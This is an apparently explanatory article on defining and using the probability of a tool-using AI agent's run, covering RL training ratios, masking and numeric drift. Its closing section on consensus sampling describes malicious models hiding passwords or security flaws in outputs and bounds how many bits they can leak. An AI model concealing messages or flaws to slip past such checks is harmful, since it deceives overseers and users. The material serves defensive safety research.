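# Is the Probability of an AI Agent's Answer Defined When It Uses Tools?

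## What the probability of an agent's run is made of

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by writing text. Outside software acts on some of that text, for example by searching the web, running a program or sending a message to a customer. The model reads the result as more text and continues writing, and after some number of rounds it gives an answer. On its own, a language model assigns a probability to every piece of text it could write. One might expect an agent to assign a probability to every answer it could give, and researchers in several areas want that number. Some training methods raise the probability of runs that went well. One proposed safety guarantee compares the probabilities that different models give to the same output. Evaluators want to know how often an agent will get a task right.

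The model generates only part of an agent's run. A *trajectory* is the full record of one run, in order: the task, the model's outputs, the tool responses and the final answer. An *action* is a stretch of text that the model generates, whether reasoning, a tool call or the answer. An *observation* is text that comes from outside the model, such as a search result, a program's output or a user's reply. The *environment* is everything that produces observations, including any hidden state.

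### From tokens to runs

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. Software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step until it draws a marker that ends the reply. The probability of a whole reply is defined as the product of the probabilities of its tokens and the end marker. For example, a reply of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8, followed by an end marker with probability 0.9, has probability 0.36. If the model is certain to stop eventually, the probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1.

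Now allow one tool call. The model writes a search query, a₁. The software around the model recognises the query, halts generation, sends the query to a search engine and pastes the result, o₁, into the text. The model then resumes and writes its answer, a₂, with the result in view. The chain rule of probability gives

P(a₁, o₁, a₂) = P(a₁) × P(o₁ | a₁) × P(a₂ | a₁, o₁)

The model supplies the first and last terms, each of them a product of token probabilities. The middle term belongs to the search engine. With more tool calls the two kinds of term keep alternating, and since the order of multiplication makes no difference, one can collect them into two groups:

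trajectory probability = policy factor × environment factor

The *policy factor* is the product of the model's probabilities for its actions, each given the history so far. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a rule for choosing an action based on the history. The *environment factor* is the product of the probabilities of the observations, each given the history and the latest action.

*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives this split for agents in general. The agent draws each action from a distribution that depends on the language model, its tools and the record so far. The environment then draws an observation that depends on the action and a state, and a deterministic rule updates the state. The state consists of the conversation log, which the agent can read in full, and the condition of an underlying system, such as an airline's booking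 database, which the agent sees only through its tool calls. The probability of the trajectory is the product of all the action terms, all the observation terms and one term for the task and the user's opening request. That last term drops out here because the task and the request are taken as given.

Oh and colleagues condition each observation on the state, including the hidden database, but a person who has only the record of a run does not know the state and has to average over the states that fit the record. Suppose a search engine keeps two indexes and uses one of them throughout any given day. On 70% of days it uses the old index, which always returns page A for a certain query. On the other days it uses the new one, which always returns page B. A first search returns page A with probability 0.7. If it does, a second identical search on the same day is certain to return page A. The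 environment factor for getting page A twice is therefore 0.7, not 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Because the probability of each result depends on the earlier ones, an environment factor can't be computed from a single number per tool. Oh and colleagues also concede that their formulation may not suit an environment that changes randomly on its own, as many real ones do.

The policy factor depends on the system prompt, the list of tools and the sampling temperature, as well as on the model itself. Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before each token is drawn. From here on, "the model" means the model with all of these settings fixed.

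### One search, six runs

In a simple example, a model faces a yes-or-no question and may search the web once before it answers. It searches with probability 0.8. The search engine returns page A with probability 0.7 and page B with probability 0.3. The model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 after page A, 0.2 after page B, and 0.5 if it does not search, so there are six possible runs.

| Run | Policy factor | Environment factor | Trajectory probability |
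|---|---|---|---|
| search, A, "yes" | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.7 | 0.504 |
| search, A, "no" | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.7 | 0.056 |
| search, B, "yes" | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.3 | 0.048 |
| search, B, "no" | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.3 | 0.192 |
| no search, "yes" | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 1 | 0.100 |
| no search, "no" | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 1 | 0.100 |
| Sum | 1.80 | | 1.000 |

The *answer probability* of a given answer is the sum of the trajectory probabilities of all runs that end in that answer. For "yes" it is 0.504 + 0.048 + 0.100 = 0.652.

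The policy factors add up to 1.8, so they are not a distribution over runs. If the engine always returned page A, four runs would be possible, and their policy factors, 0.72, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.10, would add up to 1. The same holds for page B. The full table combines these two cases, which share only the runs without a search. With a thousand possible pages instead of two, the policy factors would add up to 800.2. The environment factor brings the total back to 1 because it weights each page by the probability that the engine returns it.

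If the engine changes its ranking so that it returns page A with probability 0.2 and page B with probability 0.8, the answer probability of "yes" falls to 0.144 + 0.128 + 0.100 = 0.372, even though the model hasn't changed. In general, if the engine returns page A with probability q, the answer probability is 0.26 + 0.56q, which ranges from 0.26 to 0.82. Somebody who knows everything about the model but nothing about the engine can write down this formula but can't calculate the answer probability, because they don't know q.

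A model with tools therefore defines a family of conditional distributions, one over the next action for every history. It defines a distribution over runs only together with an environment. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) indexes the distribution over trajectories by both policy and environment, and treats two policies as equivalent only if they produce the same distribution in every environment of a stated family. Two policies can match in one environment and differ in another. Suppose a second model differs from the one above only in answering "yes" with probability 0.6 after page B. With an engine that always returns page A, both models answer "yes" with probability 0.82, so no number of runs can distinguish them. With the original engine, the first model answers "yes" with probability 0.652 and the second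 with probability 0.748.

A language model can score any text, and having it score a run's observations as well as its actions produces a proper distribution over runs, but only over the runs that would occur if the model made up its own search results. Oh and colleagues compared such scores with the true probabilities on τ²-bench, a test in which an agent serves a customer played by a second language model. The true probabilities are usually unavailable, but they are known here because the customer is a language model. The researchers scored the customer's messages with the model that had written them and again with the agent's model, and the two distributions of scores differed markedly. They expect the text that tools return to pose the same problem.

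A cruder shortcut is to ignore the environment and treat the policy factor as the probability of the run. In the table, this makes "search, B, no" look 6.4 times as likely as "no search, yes", when it is 1.92 times as likely. If the engine returned page B only once in a hundred searches, the order would reverse. The model's probabilities for its own actions also predict poorly whether the run will succeed. Oh and colleagues averaged these probabilities over whole runs on τ²-bench and used low values to predict failure. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored between 0.469 and 0.645 across four combinations of model and task domain. This does not show that leaving out the environment factor caused the low scores, since a model can be confidently wrong without any tools.

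### Conditioning on the past only

Information theorists studied the same structure in communication channels, which take symbols in and give possibly garbled symbols out. Textbooks wrote the probability of the whole output, given the whole input, as a product of one-symbol terms. According to *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025), James Massey argued in 1990 that this formula cannot capture feedback, where the sender sees the output so far and uses it to choose the next input. An agent also uses feedback, because its actions are the inputs, the observations are the outputs, and it reads each observation before it acts again.

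In the search example, the engine returns page A with probability 0.7. But given everything the model wrote, which is the search and then the answer "yes", the probability that the page was A is 0.504 / (0.504 + 0.048), or about 0.91, because the model's answer is evidence about the page it read. So the ordinary conditional probability of the observations given the actions is not the environment factor. It depends on the behavior of both the engine and the model, so retraining the model would change it.

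The repair is to let each symbol depend only on what came before it. Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, define the probability of an output sequence y *causally conditioned* on an input sequence x as

P(y ‖ x) = product over i of P(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, x₁ … xᵢ)

The double bar distinguishes it from ordinary conditioning, in which every output would depend on the whole of x, including inputs that the sender had not yet chosen. For the search example this gives 0.7 for page A, as it should. Tsur and colleagues list the two properties that matter here. For each fixed input sequence, the causally conditioned probabilities of all output sequences add up to 1. And the joint probability of inputs and outputs is the product of two causally conditioned terms, one for each direction:

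P(x, y) = P(x ‖ y, one step behind) × P(y ‖ x)

If x stands for actions and y for observations, these are the policy factor and the environment factor. The conditioning is "one step behind" because the model writes each action before it sees the response. In the search example, the probabilities sum to 1 for each fixed page, which is the first property with the roles of x and y exchanged. Causal and ordinary conditioning agree when later inputs carry no further information about an earlier output, which is rarely true of an agent that reads its search results.

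*The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory* (2012) credits Gerhard Kramer with the definition of causal conditioning and Massey with the observation that the joint probability splits in this way. *Relating Granger causality to directed information theory for networks of stochastic processes* (2009) calls the sender's term the "feedback factor", which is a fair description of a policy. Both men's work follows that of Hans Marko, who developed a theory of two-way communication in the 1960s and, according to Tsur and colleagues, applied it to the social behaviour of a pair of monkeys.

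A second line of work, on the theory of ideal agents, reached the same conclusion. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter studied an agent with unlimited computing power, which he later named AIXI, in an environment it does not know. He described the environment by the probability that it supplies certain inputs to the agent, given that the agent produces certain outputs. He pointed out that the resulting universal distribution is over the inputs but not the outputs. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) state that the environment "is not a joint probability distribution on actions and percepts", where a percept is an observation together with a reward. They require the environment to be chronological, meaning that percepts up to a given time do not depend on later actions. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) likewise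 requires that an action have no effect on earlier perceptions.

Hutter's object is called in full a *chronological semimeasure*. A semimeasure is like a probability distribution except that the probabilities of the possible continuations may add up to less than 1. The shortfall is the probability that the computation behind the environment never produces another symbol. In practice, this happens to agents when a tool call hangs. If some runs never end, the answer probabilities add up to less than 1, unless "no answer" counts as an answer.

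Later work in this tradition applies the construction to both environments and agents' policies. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) writes a chronological semimeasure for either one as a product of one-step conditional probabilities. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls the two kinds "environment-like" and "policy-like". The policy-like kind gives the probability that the agent takes a sequence of actions, given that the environment produces a sequence of percepts. This is the policy factor, the only part of the run's probability that a language model can supply.

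### Four complaints under one word

Somebody who calls the probability of an agent's answer "undefined" may have any of four complaints in mind, and they call for different remedies.

The probability may exist without anyone being able to look it up. The search engine in the example has its 0.7 somewhere in its workings, but a user can only send the query and see what comes back. This is *sampling access*, the ability to draw outputs or responses without seeing their probabilities. *Evaluation access* is the ability to get the probability of a given output. Anyone who holds a model's weights has both kinds of access to the model, because the same computation that generates text can also compute the probability of existing text.

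Evaluation access and sampling access differ greatly for long texts. Suppose each token of a 200-token reply has probability one half, so the whole reply has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. Evaluation access gives this figure in one pass through the model. With only sampling access, one would have to draw replies and count how often this one appeared, which in practice it never would. Sampling works much better for coarse questions, such as how often the final answer is "yes", because many runs contribute to the same count.

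Researchers commonly have evaluation access to the model but only sampling access to the environment. They can then compute the policy factor of any recorded run but not its trajectory probability. The policy factor is enough for many uses. For instance, training methods mostly need the ratio of two models' probabilities for the same run, and the environment factor cancels in that ratio.

The answer probability is well defined, but it can be a sum with too many terms for any computer to add up exactly, so it has to be estimated. The search example has only six runs. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible reasoning texts, and the answer probability is a sum over all of them. Tools make the problem worse, but a language model that reasons before answering has it even without tools.

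Oh and colleagues note that most of the frontier models that difficult agent benchmarks target do not consistently provide output probabilities. The companies that run the models have these numbers, so giving researchers access would take a commercial or regulatory change, not a mathematical advance. Without them, according to Oh and colleagues, researchers can estimate uncertainty in two ways. They can run the agent many times and compare the results, which takes a lot of computation when each run is long, or they can ask the model how confident it is, which takes little computation but has little theory behind it.

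Providers may also hide the model's reasoning, which is part of the run. The visible output depends on this hidden text, so its probability is a sum over all the reasoning the model might have generated. Suppose the model reasons privately after reading page A and before answering. With probability 0.75, it generates reasoning that the page is reliable, and then outputs "yes" with probability 0.96. With probability 0.25, it generates reasoning that the page is doubtful, and then outputs "yes" with probability 0.72. The 0.9 in the original example is then the sum 0.75 × 0.96 + 0.25 × 0.72.

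Suppose the provider hides the reasoning but reports the probability of the final answer. The customer will see 0.96 on some runs and 0.72 on others, but never 0.9. Both reported figures are correct, but each is conditional on reasoning that the customer cannot read. The calculation is harder over several rounds. If the model has access to its earlier private reasoning, a doubt from before the first search may still influence the third, so the sum has to run over complete sequences of hidden thoughts instead of being done separately for each action. An outsider has to average over the model's hidden reasoning as well as the environment's hidden database.

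The remaining objection is the most serious: there is no number to find, because no stable distribution exists. Search engines change their rankings and websites change their pages, so the probability that a query returns a given result can change from one week to the next. The figures 0.652 and 0.372 are each correct for one version of the engine, but "the probability that the agent answers yes" doesn't refer to either until someone specifies the version and the time. More computing power would not solve this, nor would more access from the model provider.

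Without the search engine's odds, we can still bound the probability of an answer. *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (Koohestani, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats the agent and its environment as a closed loop that induces a probability distribution over records of interaction. One question in the paper is how to bound the probability that an agent enters an unsafe region when the environment is nondeterministic, meaning that nobody assigns probabilities to its choices. In the search example, if A and B are the only pages the engine can return, the model says "yes" with probability between 0.26 and 0.82, whatever the engine's odds. If the engine might return any page, including one written to force a particular answer, the range widens to between 0.1 and 0.9, limited only by the 0.2 chance that the model does not search.

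## Training agents that use tools: ratios in which the environment drops out

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts many tasks, each run gets a score called the reward, and the trainer changes the model's weights so that high-scoring runs become more likely. This works even for an agent that searches the web, although the probability of a run contains the environment factor, which the trainer usually can't compute. The trainer only has to compute how the probability changes when the weights change, or how it compares with the probability of the same run under another version of the model, and the environment factor drops out of both.

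### The gradient and the ratio

Write θ for the model's weights. The trainer wants to raise the average reward:

J(θ) = sum over all runs of P(run | θ) × R(run)

Nobody can add up all these terms, but the trainer can estimate the gradient of J, which is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises J fastest. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

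∇J(θ) = average, over runs drawn from the current model, of R(run) × ∇ log P(run | θ)

The logarithm turns the trajectory probability from a product into a sum. If hᵢ is the history before action aᵢ, and π is the model's probability for an action,

log P(run | θ) = Σ log π(aᵢ | hᵢ, θ) + Σ log P(oᵢ | hᵢ, aᵢ)

The second sum does not contain θ, because adjusting the model does not change how the search engine responds to a given query, so its gradient is zero and only the terms for the model's token probabilities remain.

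The environment affects the gradient only through how often each run occurs. In the search example from the previous section, suppose the answer "yes" earns a reward of 1 and "no" earns 0, and the trainer can adjust only p, the probability of answering "yes" after page A, which is currently 0.9. The answer probability of "yes" is 0.56p + 0.148, so its slope is 0.56. A trainer who doesn't know the engine's odds can get the same slope by counting runs. The run "search, A, yes" makes up 50.4% of the sample, and in each such run the derivative of log p is 1/0.9. The other runs contribute nothing, so the slope is 0.504/0.9 = 0.56. If the engine returned page A only 20% of the time, the same procedure would give 0.144/0.9 = 0.16, which is the correct slope for that engine.

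Fresh runs are expensive, so most training methods also reuse runs from a slightly older version of the model. To correct for the difference, they weight old runs by how much more or less likely the new model is to produce them. If π is the new policy and μ the policy that generated the runs,

P(run under π) / P(run under μ) = product over i of π(aᵢ | hᵢ) / μ(aᵢ | hᵢ)

The environment factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. After page B, the second model from the previous section answers "yes" with probability 0.6 and the first model with probability 0.2, so the run "search, B, yes" is three times as likely under the second model, however likely the search engine is to return page B. Weighting each of the first model's "yes" runs by this ratio gives 0.504 + 3 × 0.048 + 0.100 = 0.748, which is the second model's probability of answering "yes", without running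 the second model.

*InterQ-RL* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists four conditions for this identity. Both policies must face the same distribution of tasks. The environment must respond to any given history and action with the same probabilities for both. The software around the model must follow the same protocol, such as the same limit on turns. Any run that can occur under the new policy must also be possible under the old one. For example, if the old policy never searches, no weighting of its runs can show what happens when the new policy does.

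The environment's probabilities cancel even when the environment is unknown, complex or has hidden state. They cancel for the search engine with two indexes, and for a machine that runs the agent's code and adds random noise, provided the noise affects both policies equally. The next section covers a safety guarantee that compares several models' probabilities for the same output and relies on the same cancellation.

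The ratio for a whole run can be enormous. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports its logarithm on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, for a model before and after reinforcement learning. The logarithm reached about 228 for the trained model's successful runs, so those runs were roughly 10⁹⁹ times as likely under the trained model as under the original. It was about 26 for the original model's successful runs. The calculation required no probabilities from the terminal.

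Zhu and colleagues also found that the trained model's individual actions were not very unlikely under the original model, with an average negative log probability of 12.20, against 10.25 for the original model's own actions. They suggest that training mainly made the model more reliable at stringing plausible actions together. However, the whole-run figure includes the model's reasoning and the per-action figure does not, so some of the 228 may reflect a change in how the model reasons.

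### Masking the observations

Training software stores a run as one long sequence of tokens and normally computes a loss, the quantity that training reduces, for each token. For a search agent, this would treat retrieved pages as though the model had written them. If a run ended well, training would raise the probability of the text the search engine returned, such as a passage from an encyclopedia.

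Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, an early and influential system for training search agents, gave every token a label I, equal to 1 if the model generated it and 0 if the search engine supplied it. They used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard training method, restricted to tokens with I = 1:

objective = average over tokens with I = 1 of min( rₜAₜ, clip(rₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aₜ )

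Here rₜ is the new model's probability for token t divided by the old model's, and Aₜ, the advantage, estimates how much better the run went than expected. The clip removes the incentive to push rₜ further than ε from 1 in a single update. The retrieved text stays in the context, so every later probability depends on it.

Jin and colleagues applied the same mask to a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. Over whole runs, the divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio above, so the environment's probabilities cancel there too.

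A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the mask answered 43.1% of questions correctly on average across seven question-answering datasets, compared with 34.3% when trained without it. The model searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. *ZeroSearch* (2025) found a smaller gap with a 3-billion-parameter model, which averaged 36.07% with the mask and 34.53% without it.

The cancellation may not explain all of this benefit. In *SSRL* (2025), the model writes its own "search results" from memory. These tokens are actions, so the correct gradient includes them, and masking them discards part of it. Masking still improved performance, possibly because long stretches of recited text add more noise than useful signal to the update.

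Masking is now routine. *Polar* (2026) extends it to agents that run inside software the trainer did not write. It copies the generated tokens from the inference server's responses and marks only those as trainable.

The mask has an odd consequence for agents that reason partly in vectors instead of text. Zou, Qi and colleagues (2026) built such an agent in *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* and found that the usual ratio is undefined at the vector steps, because the model draws no token there and so has no token probability. They treat each vector as a deterministic result of the preceding computation and take the policy factor over the text tokens alone. During training, they replay the recorded vectors exactly.

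### Correcting for the whole history

PPO uses the ratio for one token at a time, whereas the exact identity multiplies the ratios of all the model's tokens up to that point. The difference is harmless as long as the two policies are nearly identical, but *InterQ-RL* concerns a case where they are not.

Generating runs takes up much of the cost of training an agent. One way to save money is to generate them with an 8-bit copy of the model, which rounds its weights and intermediate values to 8 bits. A separate program, the learner, keeps accurate weights and computes the updates. The rounding changes the token probabilities, so the copy that acts and the copy that learns are different policies even if they started from the same weights. The ratio that training needs then has two parts:

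new learner / 8-bit copy = (new learner / old learner) × (old learner / 8-bit copy)

PPO's clipping handles the part of the ratio that compares the new learner with the old one. The other part, which compares the old learner with the 8-bit copy, differs from 1 before any learning happens.

Hao and colleagues first align the learner with the 8-bit copy by simulating the same rounding in the learner's calculations. They measure the remaining mismatch with K3, an estimate of the KL divergence. K3 is the average of exp(δ) − δ − 1 over the model's tokens, where δ is a token's log probability under the learner minus its log probability under the copy. It is zero if the two agree on every token. In their comparison on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played in text, the median K3 over the last 20 steps shown was 1.03 without alignment and 0.029 with it. The full-precision baseline, ordinary 16-bit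 training, had a median of 0.0014, about one-twentieth of the value with alignment.

The remainder accumulates over a run. The exact ratio for a history and the next token is

(learner's probability of reaching this history / copy's probability of reaching it) × (learner's probability of this token / copy's probability of it)

Earlier methods corrected only the second bracket. Suppose the learner gives every token 0.998 times the probability that the copy gives it. The difference is small for a single token, but after 1,000 tokens the first bracket is 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, about 0.135, so the learner would reach this point in the task only about one-seventh as often as the copy does. The trainer then adjusts the model's behavior in situations the learner seldom reaches. Hao and colleagues plotted both quantities for 18,683 actions and found that they diverged as the number of turns grew.

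Errors in both directions partly cancel, but they still accumulate. If each token's log probability has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the variances add, so the total error over n tokens has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √n. After 10,000 tokens, this is 1. An error of one standard deviation then changes the run's probability by a factor of e, about 2.7, although each token's probability is off by only about 1%.

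Runs of this length do occur. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes training an agent that works in a command line for more than 300 turns on some tasks, and reports that roughly 10,000 tokens enter the loss. If the errors all had the same sign, they would add up to 100 instead of 1, which would change the ratio by a factor of about 10⁴³.

The measured errors look larger than 0.01. For small errors, K3 is about half their mean square, so a K3 of 0.0014 corresponds to a typical error of 0.05. If errors of that size are still assumed to be independent, the standard deviation of the run's log ratio reaches 1 after about 360 tokens. With alignment alone, K3 is 0.029 and the standard deviation reaches 1 after about 17 tokens. These figures are rough because a few badly mismatched tokens could produce the same average while the rest agreed almost exactly.

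Weighting each run by its exact ratio is therefore correct in principle but often useless. If the log ratios are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a hundred weighted runs carry about as much information as 37 unweighted ones. If the standard deviation is much larger, one or two runs receive nearly all the weight.

Hao and colleagues use a trimmed version instead. They add up δ over the model's tokens so far, leaving out the observations, and limit the total to between −0.025√n and +0.05√n. After 400 tokens, for example, the weight has to lie between 0.61 and 2.72. They then move each weight part of the way back towards 1, moving it less when the correction is spread more evenly within the action. In one pair of 24-token actions with almost equal total corrections, the six largest contributions made up 76% of the total in one action and 26% in the other, so the second weight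 is moved less. A fixed budget limits the total correction in each batch.

The experiments tested the method on ALFWorld; WebShop, a simulated online shop; and ScienceWorld, where the agent carries out school science experiments in text. Training lasted 400 steps for every method, and all the 8-bit methods generated their runs in the same way. The models had between 4 billion and 30 billion parameters.

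| Test | Alignment alone | InterQ-RL | Full precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, % of tasks solved | 90.4 | 96.4 | 97.1 |
| WebShop, score | 74.9 | 77.7 | 78.0 |
| ScienceWorld, score, 8B model | 65.5 | 67.8 | 66.9 |
| ScienceWorld, score, 30B model | 69.3 | 69.9 | 67.0 |

The convincing result for InterQ-RL is that its training on ALFWorld stayed stable. Alignment alone reached 95.5% at step 300 and then fell to 89.6% by step 400, while InterQ-RL ended at 95.5%. When Hao and colleagues repeated the experiments with three random seeds, the ALFWorld averages were 96.3% for InterQ-RL, 93.3% for full precision and 88.8% for alignment alone. The average for alignment alone is inflated because one of its runs collapsed to 14.2% but was counted at its last score before the collapse. With that run's final score, the average is 64.9%. On WebShop and ScienceWorld, InterQ-RL beat alignment alone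 by 0.6 to 2.3 points, often no more than the variation between seeds.

It is less clear that correcting for the history made training stable. Two simpler variants that used the same history weights without the adjustment for each action ended at 51.7% and 49.0% on average, well below making no correction. Raising the correction budget by 10% also lowered the average from 96.3% to 91.3%. But two methods that correct only the current token reached 90.6% and 92.7% when combined with the same alignment, little better than alignment alone. These comparisons suggest to me that the history contains useful information, but that training can use it only if something limits the weights.

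A small mismatch does not guarantee good results. One competing method ended with a K3 mismatch of 0.0071, lower than InterQ-RL's 0.0119, but solved only 64.1% of the ALFWorld tasks.

### Same weights, different probabilities

Rounding to 8 bits is a deliberate way to save resources, but the policy factor also varies without it. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab, traces this effect in language models. An inference server handles many users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the server adds numbers. A user's token probabilities therefore depend slightly on how many other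 people are using the server.

He asked a 235-billion-parameter model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always picks its most probable token. The model gave 80 different replies, although all 1,000 should have been identical. The replies matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When He replaced the arithmetic routines with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were the same. In a separate speed test, the replacement routines increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used inference engine, built on this work.

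The previous section treated the prompt, the tools and the temperature as fixed parts of "the model". An exact policy factor also requires fixing the arithmetic, including the batch size. Otherwise the server's load acts as a hidden state on the model's side, much as the search engine's index does on the environment's side.

The learner and the inference server usually run different software, which makes the disagreement worse. Yao, Liu and colleagues loaded the same weights into a widely used training program and a widely used inference engine, and for certain tokens one gave a probability of 1 where the other gave 0. Such tokens violate the condition that both policies can produce the same runs, at least to the precision of the figures. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, ignoring the difference caused the reward to collapse partway through training. Either weighting by the ratio or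 making the two programs agree bit for bit prevented the collapse.

Small numerical differences cause a further problem in models that route each token through a few specialised sub-networks, called experts. In the *T1* agent's model, every layer selects 8 of 256 experts for each token. A tiny difference can change that selection, so that the learner evaluates the token with a different part of the network from the one the server used. Yang and colleagues record the server's selections and make the learner use the same experts. Together with a fix for mismatched tokens, this reduced the average gap in log probability between the server and the learner from 0.021 to 0.013. The remaining gap shows that the arithmetic still differs when the tokens and experts match.

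### Same text, different tokens

A model can usually write the same text with more than one sequence of tokens. For example, the vocabulary of the Qwen2.5 models contains the tokens "The", "T" and "he". Suppose a model writes "The" as one token with probability 0.3 and as two tokens with probability 0.001. The total probability of the text is then 0.301. If the model wrote the two-token version and the trainer received only the text, the trainer would convert it into the single token and record a probability of 0.3 for a sequence that had a probability of 0.001.

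Agents are prone to this because the software around them passes messages as text and may convert the whole conversation back into tokens on every turn. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* names the problem, and *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) points out that it can occur even when the text doesn't change. But the text often does change. According to *Miles v0.1* (2026), the software may delete earlier reasoning or reformat tool calls slightly, so the trainer updates the model on "a trajectory that never occurred".

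Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, measured how sensitive training is to the choice of tokens. They took a small model learning three-digit addition and computed one update from a batch of its answers. They then recomputed the update after splitting about one token in 25 into two pieces, leaving the text unchanged. The split moved the update 0.556 times as far as replacing the whole batch with different answers. But decoding and re-encoding real outputs changed at most 5.2% of the answers and 0.08% of the tokens. They also trained models on a fixed set of answers to school maths problems, with and without a tenth of the tokens split. The unsplit version finished ahead in 14 of 18 pairs, but the confidence interval for the average difference included zero.

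A changed token can have a large effect, but simple re-encoding changes few tokens. The problem may be worse for agents, because their software re-encodes the conversation repeatedly and also edits it. He and Xie trained a maths agent that could run Python code, and without exact tokens, training collapsed before step 50. This fits the explanation, but it is a single test, and the researchers have an interest in the result because they develop a tool to prevent the problem.

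The remedy is to keep the original token numbers throughout, which LMSYS (2026) calls "token-in-token-out". In *Miles v0.1*, the server stores the tokens of each turn with their probabilities, and on the next turn it converts only the new text to tokens. The policy factor then refers to the tokens the model actually drew.

### When the tool changes between runs

Even with exact tokens and identical arithmetic, the policy ratio gives the wrong weights if the environment differs between the two sets of runs. In the earlier example, a change in the search engine's ranking cut the probability of page A from 0.7 to 0.2, which lowered the probability of answering "yes" from 0.652 to 0.372. The model stayed the same, so the policy ratio is 1 for every run, and weighting the old runs by it still gives 0.652. The correct weights are 0.2/0.7 for runs that read page A, 0.8/0.3 for runs that read page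 B and 1 for runs without a search. To calculate them, the trainer needs the engine's old and new probabilities, which the cancellation was supposed to make unnecessary.

Training mostly avoids this problem by using recent runs. In *T1*, the runs are only one update old, so a search engine or website would have little time to change. The risk is greater when somebody stores runs for months or compares two models that used a tool at different times. The problem also arises when the training tool is a stand-in for the real one. *ZeroSearch* replaces the search engine with a language model during training, and a ratio of policies cannot correct for the difference between that model and a live search engine.

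A tool's response may also depend on something about the model that the text does not record, such as its speed. If a website ends a session after one minute, a fast 8-bit copy will finish in time more often than a slower learner would. The two policies are then in different environments even if they use the same website on the same day.

Changing the protocol has a similar effect. A run that takes 20 turns has probability zero under a limit of 10, so runs collected under the lower limit contain no information about it. When Zhu and colleagues allowed fewer turns, the trained agents' advantage over the original models shrank, and on some tasks it reversed. They then trained agents with a varying limit, which made performance more consistent across limits.

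## Consensus sampling: a safety guarantee that asks for output probabilities

The ratios in the previous section compared two versions of one model. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a safety method that compares several different models, some of which may be malicious. A malicious model could hide a password in the wording of an ordinary letter, or plant a security flaw in a program that otherwise works, and inspecting the output provably can't always reveal this. The method therefore compares the probabilities that the models give to the same output. If the other models were about as likely to write the same letter, the malicious model can't have hidden much in it.

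In a talk of the same title, Adam Kalai (2025) said that humans can't do this check, because nobody can look at a picture of a cat and state the probability that they would have drawn exactly that cat. A language model can compute this probability for any text that it could have written from start to finish. An agent's run also contains text that the model didn't write, so it is unclear which probability an agent should supply.

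### The algorithm and its guarantee

An operator has k models and believes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The others may be faulty or under an attacker's control. The operator also chooses a maximum number of rounds, R. Each round has three steps:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output y from it.
2. Ask all k models for their probability of y.
3. Return y with the probability given by the acceptance ratio:

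acceptance ratio = (average of the s smallest probabilities of y) / (average of all k probabilities of y)

If the algorithm rejects y, it starts another round. After R rejections it abstains, which means that it returns no answer.

Suppose k = 3 and s = 2, and the models give a letter probabilities of 0.0010, 0.0009 and 0.0008. The acceptance ratio is 0.00085/0.0009, or about 0.94. If one model gives another letter a probability of 0.5 and the other two give it 10⁻¹², the ratio is about 6 × 10⁻¹², so the algorithm almost never returns that letter.

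The theorem covers any set U of unsafe outputs. The probability that the algorithm returns something in U is at most R times the average probability of U under the s safest models, those least likely to produce something in U. Nobody has to specify U, and the other k − s models can have any distributions.

The proof first bounds the risk of one round. A round draws y with probability equal to the average of the probabilities that the k models assign to it, which is also the denominator of the acceptance ratio. Multiplying this average by the ratio leaves the numerator, so a round draws and returns y with probability equal to the average of its s smallest probabilities. This is at most the average over any s models, including the s safest. Summing over every y in U therefore bounds the risk of one round by the average risk of the s safest models, and the risk over R rounds is at most R times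 that bound.

Kalai and colleagues also bound how much information an attacker can leak. They show that the algorithm behaves as if it drew R outputs from the safe models alone and the attacker could only influence which one it returned, if any. The attacker therefore has R + 1 options, which can convey at most log₂(R + 1) bits. With four rounds (R = 4), the limit is about 2.3 bits per prompt. The bound applies to each prompt separately, so 29 prompts could in principle leak a 20-digit card number.

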